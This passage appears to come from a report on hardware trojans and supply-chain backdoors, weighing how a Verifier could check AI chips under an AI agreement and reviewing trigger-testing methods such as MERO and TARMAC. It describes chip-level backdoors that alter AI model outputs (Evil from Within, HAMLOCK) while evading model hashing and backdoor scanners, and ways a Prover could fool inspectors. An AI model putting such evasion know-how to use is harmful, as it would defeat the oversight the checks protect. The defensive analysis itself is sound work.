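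The detector would probably do worse on real chips than on the benchmarks. Popryho and colleagues acknowledge that the Trust-Hub circuits lack the test circuitry found in real chips. This circuitry rarely switches and can look a lot like a trigger. They suggest filtering it out beforehand, but that would give an attacker a good place to hide a trojan. The eight Trust-Hub circuits in the study are also tiny, with between about 600 and 8,400 nodes. And the scores only measure how well a detector finds the kinds of trojan that researchers plant. A state could download the same circuits and detectors and revise its own trojan until none of the detectors flagged it.

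AI makes such revision easier. New York University has held a contest in which people used language models to insert trojans into chip designs. The same models could generate more varied examples for training detectors, but an attacker needs only one trojan that evades detection. The Verifier can reduce this advantage by keeping some of its detectors secret and choosing among them after the design is final, much as Wheeler's inspector can choose a compiler after the attack.

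### Trojans in AI accelerators

Trojans can also go into the AI chip. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues put one into Xilinx's commercial IP core for running AI models. A chip's designers don't know which models customers will run on it, so the team made the trojan programmable. It does nothing until someone who has a copy of the model works out which parameters to change and loads the new values into the chip. When the model runs, the trojan swaps in those values as the parameters arrive.

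In the demonstration, the trojan replaced 30 parameters of a model that recognises traffic signs, making it read a stop sign as a right-of-way sign whenever a certain pattern covered about 6 percent of the picture. The trojan enlarged the circuit by 0.24 percent and did not slow it down. The stored model never changed, so hashing the model file or scanning it for backdoors would find nothing.

If an agreement requires safety tests on particular models, a Prover could submit a model for testing and then run it on chips that alter it slightly. The model's hash would still match the declaration. The Verifier could re-run a sample of the work on clean hardware, but the answers would differ only for inputs that contained the trigger.

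It is less clear whether the attack would work on the largest models. Thirty parameters were 0.069 percent of the traffic-sign model, which had only about 43,000. The same share of a model with 100 billion parameters would be 69 million, far too many to hide in a small circuit. A much smaller share might be enough, but the traffic-sign experiment can't show whether it would be.

Another attack, HAMLOCK, divides the backdoor between the model and the chip. According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, researchers at the universities of Tennessee and Florida changed the settings of at most three artificial neurons so that they gave unusually high values when a picture contained a trigger. The model itself still classified the picture correctly, but a small circuit in the chip detected the high values and a second circuit then forced the wrong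 answer.

The simplest version of HAMLOCK worked on every triggered picture when the altered model ran on the altered chip. Without the altered chip, the model gave the wrong answer on fewer than 1 percent of the triggered pictures, and two standard tools for detecting backdoors in models found nothing. The extra circuits took up at most about 0.1 percent of the chip. Swarup Bhunia, a co-author, expects the method to carry over to language models and is working on this. HAMLOCK requires an attacker who can change both the model and the chip, as a Prover that makes its own chips could. An inspector who examined the model and the chip separately would probably approve both.

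### The official list of threats

The NSA published a catalogue of threats to custom chips on 25 August 2026, according to the agency's list of its *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*. A guarantee processor would be a custom chip. Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development* reports that the catalogue has 18 categories of compromise, including design requirements, computer systems, design software and IP cores. A summary by the security company PQShield, *NSA releases best practices for security in ASIC development*, adds that designers must treat bought-in cryptographic blocks as untrusted until someone has verified them independently.

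A companion report recommends countermeasures and, according to the chip-technology company Rambus, covers stages from the first design requirements to the user manual, including netlists, wafer manufacture, testing and packaging. This breadth is useful to a Verifier because academic papers usually propose defences for one stage and assume that nobody has tampered with the others. Jamison (2026) explains in *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* that the agency will rate each threat by the access, technology and resources it needs, its likely effect, and how reliably an attacker could aim it at a chosen target and time.

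The companion report covers only the lowest of three levels of assurance, which is meant for chips whose failure would reduce a government capability without removing anything essential. A chip that underpins an arms-control agreement would presumably belong at a higher level, and the NSA has not yet published its reports on custom chips at those levels. Rambus also notes that the report leaves out firmware and deals mostly with packages that contain a single piece of silicon, whereas a large AI chip combines several.

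The agency's guide for programmable chips does cover the highest level, where the attacker is a state that can exploit several difficult points of access. It tells buyers to reject IP cores whose code the supplier has scrambled, and to examine the rest for malicious functions. A Verifier could demand both, but the guide also relies on staff with security clearances and Pentagon-approved vendors, which a Verifier examining a rival's chip does not have.

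### How many people would have to know

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a 2025 NIST paper by Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, rates the severity of trojan insertion by different groups of conspirators on a scale from 0 to 10. If the designer, the manufacturer and the company that combines the circuit blocks all work together, the severity is 10. It falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. The designer matters more because it knows the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that testers will almost never set off, while a manufacturer has to add circuitry to a finished layout, where it is easier to see.

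The numbers give only a ranking, and Rekhi and colleagues leave it to users to define a more exact scale. The ranking is still notable because most research on trojans has concentrated on the foundry. They also reason that a larger conspiracy can insert more trojans, which makes it more likely that one will escape detection. This may be the wrong measure for a state cheating on a treaty, because discovery of any one trojan could expose the whole scheme and every extra conspirator might talk.

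The person Baker and colleagues interviewed expected many employees to learn of a change to an existing mask. This gives a Verifier some protection against a trojan that the foundry adds late, but none against one that comes from an IP core or the design software. The first masks would already contain that trojan, so the factory staff would be making what the customer ordered and would have no change to notice.

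The more people a conspiracy involves, the sooner it is likely to be exposed. Suppose each member has a 1 percent chance per year of revealing it, independently of the others. Three people would have an 86 percent chance of keeping the secret for five years, but a hundred would have less than a 1 percent chance. The real risk per person depends on loyalty, fear and what a whistleblower could expect in return, and it might be much lower in a police state. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as separate layers of verification. They expect whistleblower programmes to succeed or fail depending on the number and loyalty of the accomplices, and interviews depending on whether accomplices can lie without being caught.

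An attack at the design stage can involve only a few people. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* notes that thousands of engineers may have access to a chip during its creation, but relatively few design each part. An intelligence service could place one officer at a supplier of circuit blocks, and the officer's colleagues could pass any interview because they would not know about the attack.

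## Backdoors reported in chips and servers already in use

An intelligence service can get a backdoor into a company's products by placing an officer on the company's staff or by buying the company. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The backdoor in Crypto AG's machines is the best proven of any in equipment that governments relied on, because the CIA's own records document it. For other reported backdoors, the public evidence ranges from a key that anyone can test on a door card to a story for which nobody has publicly produced a device.

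### Crypto AG and its secret owners

Crypto AG sold machines for encrypting diplomatic and military messages to more than 120 countries. According to Crypto Museum, an online museum of cipher equipment, the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, each held half the company's shares from June 1970, and the CIA was the sole owner from June 1994. Miller (2020) exposed the operation in the *Washington Post* article *‘The intelligence coup of the century’*. The newspaper and the German broadcaster ZDF had together obtained a classified CIA history.

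An electronic cipher machine combines each message with a long stream of characters that should look random to outsiders. For the rigged machines, NSA cryptographers designed generators whose streams looked random but repeated early enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. The machines had no master key, so the agency still had to intercept the messages and break the code. As with Dual EC, a customer who tested the machine would have seen it work normally. The company also sold secure versions to a few friendly governments, so a suspicious customer who borrowed a machine from one of them would have examined a secure one.

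The CIA and the BND declined to comment, but American and German officials did not dispute that the documents were genuine. GPDel (2020), a report by the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, provided confirmation from a third government. The committee found that Swiss intelligence had known about the ownership since 1993 and had used that knowledge to read foreign messages itself, without telling the responsible minister.

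A few people came close to exposing the scheme. The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century-6* reprints the *Post*'s account of Peter Frutiger, a Crypto engineer who travelled to Damascus to deal with Syrian complaints and apparently fixed the machines' weaknesses without permission. The NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic traffic, and in 1977 Crypto's chief executive fired Frutiger. After the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina suspected that its machines had exposed its communications to the British. Crypto sent an expert to Buenos Aires. He blamed an outdated speech scrambler and said the main machine was unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying from Crypto.

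Switzerland's neutrality helped sell the machines. Parties to an AI agreement may be similarly tempted to have a company in a neutral country make the verification chip. They would have to find out who really owned the company, and they should inspect the chip's design as carefully as they would a rival's.

### Equipment the NSA opened in transit

The NSA has also altered other companies' products after they left the factory. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal NSA article that Edward Snowden had leaked the year before. It describes how staff intercepted shipments of servers and routers, took them to a secret location and installed "beacon implants", devices that would later contact the agency from inside the target's network. They then repackaged the equipment and sent it on to the customer.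 Photographs in the article show staff opening a box and working on the equipment inside.

One shipment was bound for Syria's state telecommunications company, which wanted the equipment for its internet backbone. Several months after the interception, a beacon in the equipment contacted the NSA. The NSA then found that the country's mobile phone network used the same backbone, and it began automatically collecting records of who called whom and where they were. That access led it to other mobile networks in the region.

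The Intercept's *Everybody Does It* describes a 2013 slide about another success, in which the agency intercepted an order from a Chinese manufacturer for a network that would carry classified phone calls. According to an internal wiki of the US intelligence agencies, France's foreign intelligence service began delivering computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services in 2002, and by 2004 it could read everything on them.

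In December 2013 the magazine *Der Spiegel* published parts of an NSA catalogue of spying tools. *Shopping for Spy Gear* (Appelbaum, Horchert and Stöcker, 2014) reported that the catalogue offered ways into many common devices. Illinois Public Media's *Report Details NSA's Alleged High-Tech Tricks For Snaring Data* reported that the tools included USB plugs with hidden radios and monitor cables that transmit data to agents, and that much of the software dated from 2008. Another tool was a small circuit board that worked through the processor's debugging port in certain Dell servers. The published pages describe extra components and altered firmware, but no changes to the silicon of an existing chip.

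Greenwald's photographs showed a box from Cisco, a network equipment company. Cisco responded in *Internet Security Necessary for Global Technology Economy* that it did not work with any government to weaken its products, and that governments should not interfere with lawful deliveries. Schneier on Security's *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (2015) noted that the company later began shipping some equipment to fake addresses to hide who the real customer was.

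No customer appears to have publicly shown one of the implants, so the evidence comes from the agency's own documents rather than from laboratory examination. The unit that wrote them may have exaggerated its successes to colleagues, but it had little reason to invent the whole practice.

An inspection that ends at the factory can't detect implants added when hardware is intercepted in transit. A Verifier would need to guard approved network taps all the way to the data centre, or wait until after installation to choose which ones to take apart. An extra component is easier to find than an altered transistor, because an inspector can compare the circuit board with photographs of an approved one. An implant that changes only the firmware would not show up in the photographs.

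### The ProASIC3 and its factory key

Two researchers in England, Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), reported in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* that they had found a backdoor in the ProASIC3 by studying the chip itself. The ProASIC3 is a reconfigurable chip (FPGA) from the American company Actel, which by then belonged to Microsemi. Customers load their own circuit design into the chip, and Actel promised that nobody could read the design back out, because the chip had no circuitry for doing so. Skorobogatov and Woods found from internet searches that manufacturers used the chip in weapons, aircraft and nuclear power plants.

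They accessed the chip through its JTAG port, a standard connection for factory testing, and learned the ordinary commands from files in Actel's design software. They then tried the other possible commands and measured how much data each one accepted, which revealed many that Actel had not documented. One of these required a 128-bit key.

The key was far too long to guess, but the chip's power consumption changed slightly when part of a guess was right. The key check had strong protection against this kind of measurement, and the researchers estimated that standard laboratory equipment would need about 2,000 years to extract the key. Their sensor, with parts costing less than $100, extracted it in about a day. The same key worked on every ProASIC3 and on three related product families.

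The key gave access to undocumented functions, which Skorobogatov and Woods eventually used to read out a customer's design. In their conference slides, which are more precise than the paper, they explained that the key unlocked a factory test and debugging mode. Unlocking this mode did not automatically make the design readable. The researchers first had to work out what individual bits in the chip's control registers did.

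Microsemi initially said it could neither confirm nor deny the findings, according to Scientific American's *A Hacker-Ready Chip*. It also said, in a statement in eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*, that it had disabled the test facility in all shipped chips and that entering it required the customer's own passcode. Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012) quotes the researchers' reply that the passcode protected the test facility only if the customer set a special fuse, and that the company did not tell customers about the fuse. Skorobogatov later reported in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that Microsemi had reviewed the findings with him and confirmed that they concerned the factory test interface.

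The function was a design backdoor whatever Actel built it for, and the remaining dispute is about Actel's intent. Skorobogatov and Woods argue that the backdoor was deliberate, because they found traces of it in Actel's design software and it formed part of the chip's security system. This shows that engineers built the function on purpose, but they could have meant it as a test mode. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for Actel's promise that the design could not be read out. The security researcher Robert Graham, in Errata Security's *Chinese/military backdoor* (2012), suspected that the chip had several levels of security and that the researchers had broken into one that customers could have locked. He thought both sides could be right, but he criticised Microsemi for ignoring that the researchers had read out a design.

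Early news reports blamed China, partly because the researchers had described the chip as an American military chip "manufactured in China". The researchers replied in the University of Cambridge's *Research project* (2012), a log of their work, that Actel itself had inserted the backdoor. No other laboratory appears to have published a replication, but if Microsemi did confirm the interface, it almost certainly exists. Nobody can remove it from chips already in use, because it is in the silicon.

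A Prover could use such a key to steal a design. If a network tap contained a ProASIC3, anyone with the key could also reprogram the tap after inspectors had approved it.

### Fudan's access cards

A more recent discovery is easier to check. In August 2024, Philippe Teuwen of the French security company Quarkslab published a universal key for the FM11RF08S, a chip that Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics makes for contactless cards, which offices and hotels use to open doors. The chip is compatible with MIFARE Classic, an older design with well-known weaknesses, but Fudan had added protection against the usual attacks.

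Teuwen sent the card commands outside the normal protocol, and it responded to some of them. Those commands gave access with a key that was the same on every card. Anyone who knew this key and had a few minutes with a card could recover all the secret keys its owner had set and then copy the card. Teuwen found another universal key in Fudan's previous generation of chips that also worked on some old cards from the European manufacturers NXP and Infineon.

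Open-source software for card readers now includes the attack, so anyone with a suitable reader and a card can repeat it. Fudan does not appear to have explained publicly what the keys were for. They may have been for factory testing, as in the ProASIC3. One of them also appears in other companies' cards, which suggests a shared or copied design more than a plan to spy on hotel guests, though a burglar could use the key in either case.

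Teuwen and the Cambridge team both found hidden access by looking for undocumented commands. The ProASIC3 scan took two weeks and did not damage the chip, so a Verifier could easily do the same on every port of a verification chip. These searches worked because the chips responded to unfamiliar commands. A more careful designer could make a chip ignore a secret command unless it came with the correct 128-bit key, and a scan would then find nothing.

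### Supermicro's motherboards

In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek*, citing 17 anonymous sources, alleged that Chinese military operatives had planted tiny chips on motherboards during manufacture in China. According to the article, the American company Supermicro sold the boards, which reached about 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. It said the added chip connected to the server's baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets administrators repair the server remotely, much as Intel's Management Engine does for office computers.

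Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all issued detailed denials of Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Big Hack*. The story includes a statement from Amazon denying that it knew of malicious chips or worked with the FBI on them. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw no reason to doubt the companies. An outside firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious chips, and two experts named in the story said they were sceptical of it. Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, pointed out that Bloomberg had not produced an affected motherboard, according to MacRumors' *Supermicro CEO Joins Cook in Calling for Bloomberg to Retract Supply Chain* (2018).

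Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a second investigation in February 2021. Schneier on Security's *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* quotes Bloomberg's claim, based on accounts from 14 former officials, that the FBI had begun monitoring a small group of Supermicro workers around 2012. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Years later, Bloomberg doubles down on disputed Supermicro supply chain hack story*, officials allegedly kept the servers off classified networks but left many others unaltered, so that China would not realise they knew. Mike Janke, a former Navy SEAL turned investor, said on the record that two companies had examined the tampered boards and confirmed that they contained extra chips. Supermicro (2021) called the story a "mishmash" of old allegations, and the NSA told Bloomberg that it could not confirm the new claims. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s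 ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, described the original report as widely disputed.

The number of sources is the best argument for the story. More than 50 people contributed to the 2021 version, so there was very likely some investigation. But an investigation of employees is not evidence that anyone found a chip, and people who attended the same briefing or heard about it from each other are not independent witnesses. The companies also issued specific denials, and American companies can face serious legal consequences for misleading their shareholders.

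A bigger problem for the story is that, eight years after it first appeared, nobody has published a photograph, an X-ray or a circuit diagram of an affected board that others could check. Schneier on Security's *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018) argues that if someone had put malicious chips on motherboards in large numbers, a photograph would have appeared by then. A motherboard is also far easier to examine than the inside of a chip. The attack was technically possible, and the computer scientist Nicholas Weaver told The Intercept that it would have worked. But the story remains unproven, and the version with dozens of affected companies is probably wrong.

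### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It did not publish any technical analysis, firmware or tests. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer also denied that they contained kill switches or spyware.

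In May 2025, before the summons, the US congressman Bill Foster had said that much of the technology for locating chips was already built into Nvidia's products. Even if Foster was right, that would not prove the Chinese allegation, because locating a chip requires no hidden circuit. A server can send the chip a random number to sign, then time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Using three or four servers in different places can narrow down the location. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was developing optional software to help data centre operators track their chips. A backdoor would let someone locate a chip or switch it off without the owner's knowledge.

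Chinese laboratories could investigate further without Nvidia's help by running an H20 on an isolated network, recording everything it tried to send and looking for undocumented commands on its ports. These tests might expose a chip that regularly reported its position, but they would be much less likely to expose a shutdown function that waited for a secret signal. Outsiders also cannot confirm Nvidia's denial, because the company controls the signed firmware.

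### What the lack of a confirmed foundry trojan means

The six cases differ in how the access got into the device as well as in how good the evidence is. In order of strength, they are:

| Case | Where the change was made | Public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | The company's own designs | CIA history and a Swiss parliamentary inquiry | Confirmed |
| NSA interception | In transit | The agency's internal documents | Well documented, but no implant on display |
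| Fudan cards | Chip design | Working keys | Anyone can repeat it; purpose unknown |
| ProASIC3 | Chip design | Measurements and the maker's reported confirmation | Access is real; purpose disputed |
| Supermicro | Board manufacture (alleged) | Mostly anonymous sources | Unproven and denied |
| Nvidia H20 | Chip or firmware (alleged) | None | Unproven and denied |

People who study hardware trojans often remark that nobody has publicly confirmed a malicious circuit that a foundry added to a chip in service, and none of these cases contradicts them. The Supermicro story is about extra chips on a board, the altered constant in Juniper's NetScreen firewalls was in software, and A2 was a laboratory experiment. The closest thing to a counterexample is a rumour that *IEEE Spectrum* reported in 2008. Syrian radar had failed to warn of an Israeli air raid the year before, and some observers speculated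 that a manufacturer had built a hidden off switch into the radar's processors. Nobody has publicly produced such a chip.

The more likely researchers were to find and report such a trojan, the more reassuring it is that they haven't. Suppose someone believed there was a 10 percent chance that at least one was in use. If researchers had a 90 percent chance of exposing it, their failure to do so should lower that estimate to about 1 percent. If they had only a 1 percent chance, the estimate should fall only to 9.9 percent.

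A crude trojan in a widely sold chip probably has a fairly high chance of being exposed, because large customers investigate chips that fail or give wrong answers, but the chance is probably low for a small trojan with a good trigger. Proving that a foundry added a circuit would require comparing the chip with its layout, which usually only the designer and the foundry have, and a designer who found a trojan would have a commercial reason not to disclose it.

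Governments also keep such discoveries secret. Swiss intelligence knew about Crypto AG 27 years before the public did, and it took advantage of the secret. In a 2009 assessment published by The Intercept, US intelligence agencies admitted that they lacked the access and technology to reliably detect supply-chain tampering, and that victims and investigators were unwilling to report incidents. The agencies may have better tools now, but they would still have reasons not to announce what they found.

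Another explanation is that attackers have had little need for foundry trojans. Buying the vendor, intercepting a shipment or exploiting a firmware flaw takes less skill than altering a finished chip layout, and interception let the NSA choose which customer to target. Eva Galperin of EFF told The Intercept that attacks during design or manufacture are very risky for the attacker, who has many safer alternatives. The absence of known cases may therefore reflect a preference for other methods rather than an inability to plant foundry trojans.

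A strict AI agreement could change that preference. If inspectors guarded every shipment, read the firmware and studied the design, they would block most of the methods that intelligence services are known to have used. A state that still wanted to cheat would then have a stronger reason to tamper with chips at the foundry than any attacker has had so far.

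## MERO and testing a chip for rarely activated circuits

The simplest way to look for a foundry trojan is to run the chip and check its outputs. Factories do this to every chip they sell, and an inspector could do it to a sample of verification chips without damaging them. The inspector would need different inputs, though, because factories choose theirs to find manufacturing defects.

### What a factory test looks for

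A speck of dust can break a wire or connect it to its neighbour. Test engineers usually represent such damage as a stuck-at fault, meaning that one wire always carries 0, or always carries 1, whatever value it should carry. For each possible fault in the netlist, software searches for an input that would make a damaged chip give a different output from a good one. A million wires have two million possible stuck-at faults, a long but finite list. Other tests check that signals arrive on time.

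Most chips contain a scan chain to help with this. In test mode it links the chip's registers end to end, so testers can load any values, run the circuit for one clock cycle and read out the results.

A small circuit based on an example in *Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans* (Lyu and Mishra, 2021) shows what these tests miss. It has five inputs, x1 to x5, and five gates that produce four signals.

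| Signal | Equals 1 when | Rare value |
|---|---|---|
| A | x1 or x4 is 1 | 0 |
| B | x2 is 1 and x3 is 0 | 1 |
| C | x3 and x4 are both 0 | 1 |
| D | x3 and x4 are equal, or x5 is 1 | 0 |

Each signal takes its rare value for 8 of the 32 possible inputs. Suppose the foundry adds a trojan that acts only when A, B and C all have their rare values. A factory could test the circuit with the inputs 00100, 01010 and 10000 (the digits are x1 to x5 in order). Together, these inputs make every gate in the netlist produce both a 0 and a 1, so they would expose any gate whose output was stuck. But none of them sets off the trojan, whose gates aren't in the netlist.

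An attacker at the foundry may already know which inputs the tests will use. *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection*, by Jain, Zhou and Guin, points out that the foundry often runs the tests, so it can design a trojan that the tests don't activate.

### How MERO chooses its inputs

In *MERO* (short for "multiple excitation of rare occurrence"), Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues (2009) proposed a set of tests to detect trojans. They assumed that an attacker would build a trigger from signals that seldom take a particular value, because a combination of rare values is unlikely to occur by accident.

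The software first simulates the clean netlist with 100,000 random inputs and counts how often each signal is 0 or 1. Chakraborty and colleagues called a value rare if it appeared at most 20 percent of the time. The software then ranks the random inputs by how many rare values each one produces. Starting with the highest-ranked input, it flips one bit at a time and keeps a flip only if the number of rare values goes up. It stops when every rare signal has taken its rare value at least N times, where N was 1,000 in most of the experiments.

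In the small circuit, the input 01100 gives A and D their rare values. Flipping x1 makes A lose its rare value and flipping x2 changes nothing, so the software undoes both flips. Flipping x3 makes D lose its rare value but gives B and C theirs, so the software keeps that flip. The new input, 01000, triggers the trojan.

Repetition helps because each occurrence of one rare value is another chance for the others to coincide with it. Of the eight inputs that give A its rare value, two set off the trojan. A single input chosen at random from the eight would therefore have a 25 percent chance of finding it, and ten random choices would have a 94 percent chance. For a trigger made of q independent signals, the expected number of activations is roughly

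N × p<sub>2</sub> × p<sub>3</sub> × … × p<sub>q</sub>

where each p is the probability that one of the other signals takes its rare value. If N is 1,000 and every p is 10 percent, a four-signal trigger should fire about once during the test. An eight-signal trigger should fire 0.0001 times, so the test would almost certainly miss it.

Chakraborty and colleagues tried the method on eight circuits from academic benchmark collections, with about 1,000 to 6,500 nodes each. They simulated up to 100,000 randomly placed trojans per circuit, each of which altered one signal. The averages, in percent, were:

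| Tests | Two-signal trojans activated | Two-signal trojans detected | Four-signal trojans activated | Four-signal trojans detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory tests | 74.6 | 58.1 | 19.7 | 13.4 |
| 100,000 random tests | 98.8 | 88.2 | 88.7 | 72.3 |
| MERO, about 14,500 tests | 99.4 | 94.0 | 93.5 | 82.8 |

The factory tests did badly, as expected, but random testing did surprisingly well. Random testing detected more four-signal trojans than MERO in three of the eight circuits, and MERO's better average comes mostly from two other circuits. MERO's clearer advantage is that it needs about 85 percent fewer tests.

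That saving matters more to a factory than to a treaty inspector. A chip that has a chain of 10,000 registers and loads 100 million bits a second can run about 10,000 scan tests a second, so the random tests would take ten seconds and MERO's about one and a half. The difference adds up for a factory that makes millions of chips, but an inspector with a few sample chips would prefer better coverage.

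### Rare signals that can occur together

MERO performs poorly on longer triggers, as the formula predicts. Lyu and Mishra's method, TARMAC, searches directly for large groups of signals that can take their rare values at the same time. It builds a graph in which each rare signal is a point, and joins two points if some input gives both signals their rare values. The signals in any workable trigger must then form a clique, a group of points that are all joined to each other.

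Some cliques can't work as triggers. In the small circuit, A, B and D are all joined to one another, but they can't all take their rare values at once, because A requires x4 to be 0, B requires x3 to be 0, and D requires x3 and x4 to differ. TARMAC therefore builds each group one signal at a time, in random order, and uses a logic solver to check that some input still gives every signal in the group its rare value. When TARMAC can add no more signals, the solver produces that input as a test.

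A single test input that gives 200 signals their rare values sets off every trigger that an attacker could build from eight of those values. There are about 55 trillion such triggers.

Lyu and Mishra compared the methods on nine circuits with 1,000 eight-signal triggers each. On average, random tests activated 13.4 percent of the triggers, MERO 30.7 percent and TARMAC 93.1 percent. On a small MIPS processor, MERO took 76 hours to generate tests that activated 0.2 percent of the triggers. TARMAC took less than five and a half hours to generate the same number of tests, which activated 95.6 percent.

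*DETERRENT* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) searches for groups of rare signals with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The program adds one signal at a time, and its reward is the square of the group's size, so the reward grows faster than the group. On the four circuits where a full comparison was possible, its tests activated 96 percent of four-signal triggers, compared with 84 percent for TARMAC, 87 percent for an earlier reinforcement-learning method and 10 percent for a commercial program for factory tests.

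DETERRENT also needed 169 times fewer tests on average, but two circuits account for nearly all of that reduction. For the other five circuits in the average, it reduced the number of tests by between 1 percent and about 80 percent. On the MIPS processor, DETERRENT's 1,304 tests activated 97 percent of the triggers, while TARMAC's 25,000 activated all of them.

### Trojans designed around the tests

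All these experiments placed their trojans at random among the rare signals, which a real attacker has no reason to do. *ATTRITION* (Gohil, Guo and colleagues, 2022) measured how much this matters on eight circuits of up to about 193,000 gates. TARMAC activated about 85 percent of randomly placed trojans but only about a quarter of those placed to avoid detection. Random tests, MERO, TARMAC and two other methods together activated 36 percent of the trojans placed to avoid detection. The simulated attacker knew which kinds of test the defender might use but not the actual inputs, so keeping the inputs secret was not enough to prevent evasion.

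Size was a problem too. In an encryption circuit of 161,000 gates, MERO activated none of the trojans, even those placed at random, and TARMAC activated 52 percent of the randomly placed ones. Gohil and colleagues gave each method 24 hours to generate its tests, and a government could allow months. But the guarantee processor might be hundreds of times larger than these circuits, and Popryho and colleagues note that recent methods for activating triggers still require substantial computation on large designs.

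An attacker can also design a trojan whose trigger doesn't rely on rare signals. *TroLL* (Liu, Jayasena and colleagues, 2023) tested trojans of this kind in an encryption circuit, a hashing circuit and a multiplier. When the trigger was 12 bits long, random tests found 86 to 99 percent of the trojans, depending on the circuit. Tests generated by MERO's method found 5 to 62 percent, and TARMAC's found at most 15 percent. An inspector who used only the specialised tests would have found fewer of these trojans than one who chose inputs at random, because the specialised tests are designed to activate rare signals.

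Liu and colleagues then adapted both methods to seek common values as well as rare ones. The adapted tests found at least 99 percent of the 12-bit triggers and 34 to 85 percent of the 16-bit triggers, but at most 1 percent of the 24-bit ones.

The 24-bit result makes testing look weaker than it is. The success rates for random testing suggest that each circuit received only about 7,000 to 26,000 random tests. A real chip running 10,000 a second would hit a 24-bit trigger after 28 minutes on average. But an attacker can use a longer trigger, and Liu and colleagues conclude that no method based purely on testing is likely to keep up with longer triggers.

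### Testing a processor without its netlist

MERO and its successors need a clean netlist to work out which signals are rare. A government that buys a rival's processor usually has only the chip and its manual. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) tries to get around this by studying an open-source processor that runs the same instructions. Processors with the same instruction set share many unusual events, such as a misaligned memory access or a division by zero, even if their circuits differ.

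The researchers ran ordinary programs on the open design to find its rare events, then had a language model write a short program to cause each one. If a program failed to compile, ran for too long or didn't cause the event, the software returned the failure to the model for another attempt. The researchers then ran the finished programs on simulations of two other processors, whose internal designs were not used to write the programs. On the first, which had the same instruction set as the open design, the programs caused 253 of the 304 rarest events, or 83 percent. The second had a different instruction set, so the model translated the programs, which then caused 85 percent of its rarest events.

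These events are much easier targets than a careful attacker's trigger, because Hasan and colleagues included events that occurred as often as 5 percent of the time. The programs did less well on sequences of events in the part of the processor that fetches instructions, activating about 60 percent of them. Hasan and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, so current models would probably write better programs.

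The method would suit a guarantee processor built around an open instruction set, but Nvidia's AI chips have no open-source counterpart that inspectors could use to identify the rare events.

### Activated but unseen

A test that activates a trojan detects it only if the resulting error reaches an output or a register that testers can read. The error may be blocked at a gate whose other input already fixes the result. This is why MERO activated 93.5 percent of the four-signal trojans but detected only 82.8 percent. The main results for TARMAC, DETERRENT and COVERT measure activation, so they overstate how many trojans a tester would catch.

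Designers can narrow the gap by adding test points, extra connections that make internal signals readable. In one small circuit, five well-chosen points raised MERO's detection rate by about 4 percent. A purpose-built verification chip could include many more. But a Prover might use the test points and the scan chain to read out the signing key, so the designers would have to disable both after inspectors finish testing and before the chip enters service.

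Checking a chip's answers also won't expose a trojan that leaks the signing key without causing an error.

MERO is also weak against triggers that need a long sequence of events. In tests on three circuits, it detected an average of 88 percent of trojans that counted up to 32 occurrences of a two-signal condition. But counting to 32 takes only a five-bit counter, and an attacker can easily build a much longer one. A scan chain doesn't help testers advance a foundry's hidden counter, because the counter's registers aren't on the chain. Jain and colleagues explain that adding them would make the chip fail its factory test.

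That absence can reveal the trojan. Jain and colleagues describe an experiment in which Stern and colleagues shone an infrared laser through the back of a chip, which is transparent at that wavelength. Stern's team mapped all the registers that responded to the clock, then sent alternating ones and zeros through the scan chain and mapped the registers that responded to those. Any register on the first map but not the second didn't belong to the declared design. This method finds hidden counters without activating them, but it misses a capacitor trigger like A2's, which contains no register.

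### What an inspector can conclude from a pass

If inspectors run a trillion random tests split across 100 identical chips and see no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that the chips give wrong answers to fewer than three in a trillion random inputs. At 10,000 tests a second per chip, this would take about 12 days. The result is excellent evidence against accidental faults but much weaker evidence against sabotage, because a trillion random tests would almost certainly miss a 64-bit trigger that the Prover could set off at will.

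When tests target likely triggers, how much a pass should reassure an inspector depends on how the attacker chose the trigger. Suppose an inspector initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a chip contains a trojan. If the tests would expose 85 percent of trojans, as TARMAC might if the attacker placed them at random, a pass should lower the estimate to about 4 percent. If the tests would expose only 25 percent because the attacker planned for them, a pass should lower it only to about 16 percent. Both estimates are optimistic because they assume that every activated trojan produces a visible error.

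If the designer may be dishonest, the Verifier also can't take the expected answers from the designer's netlist. It would have to work them out from the specification, for example with its own software model of the guarantee processor.

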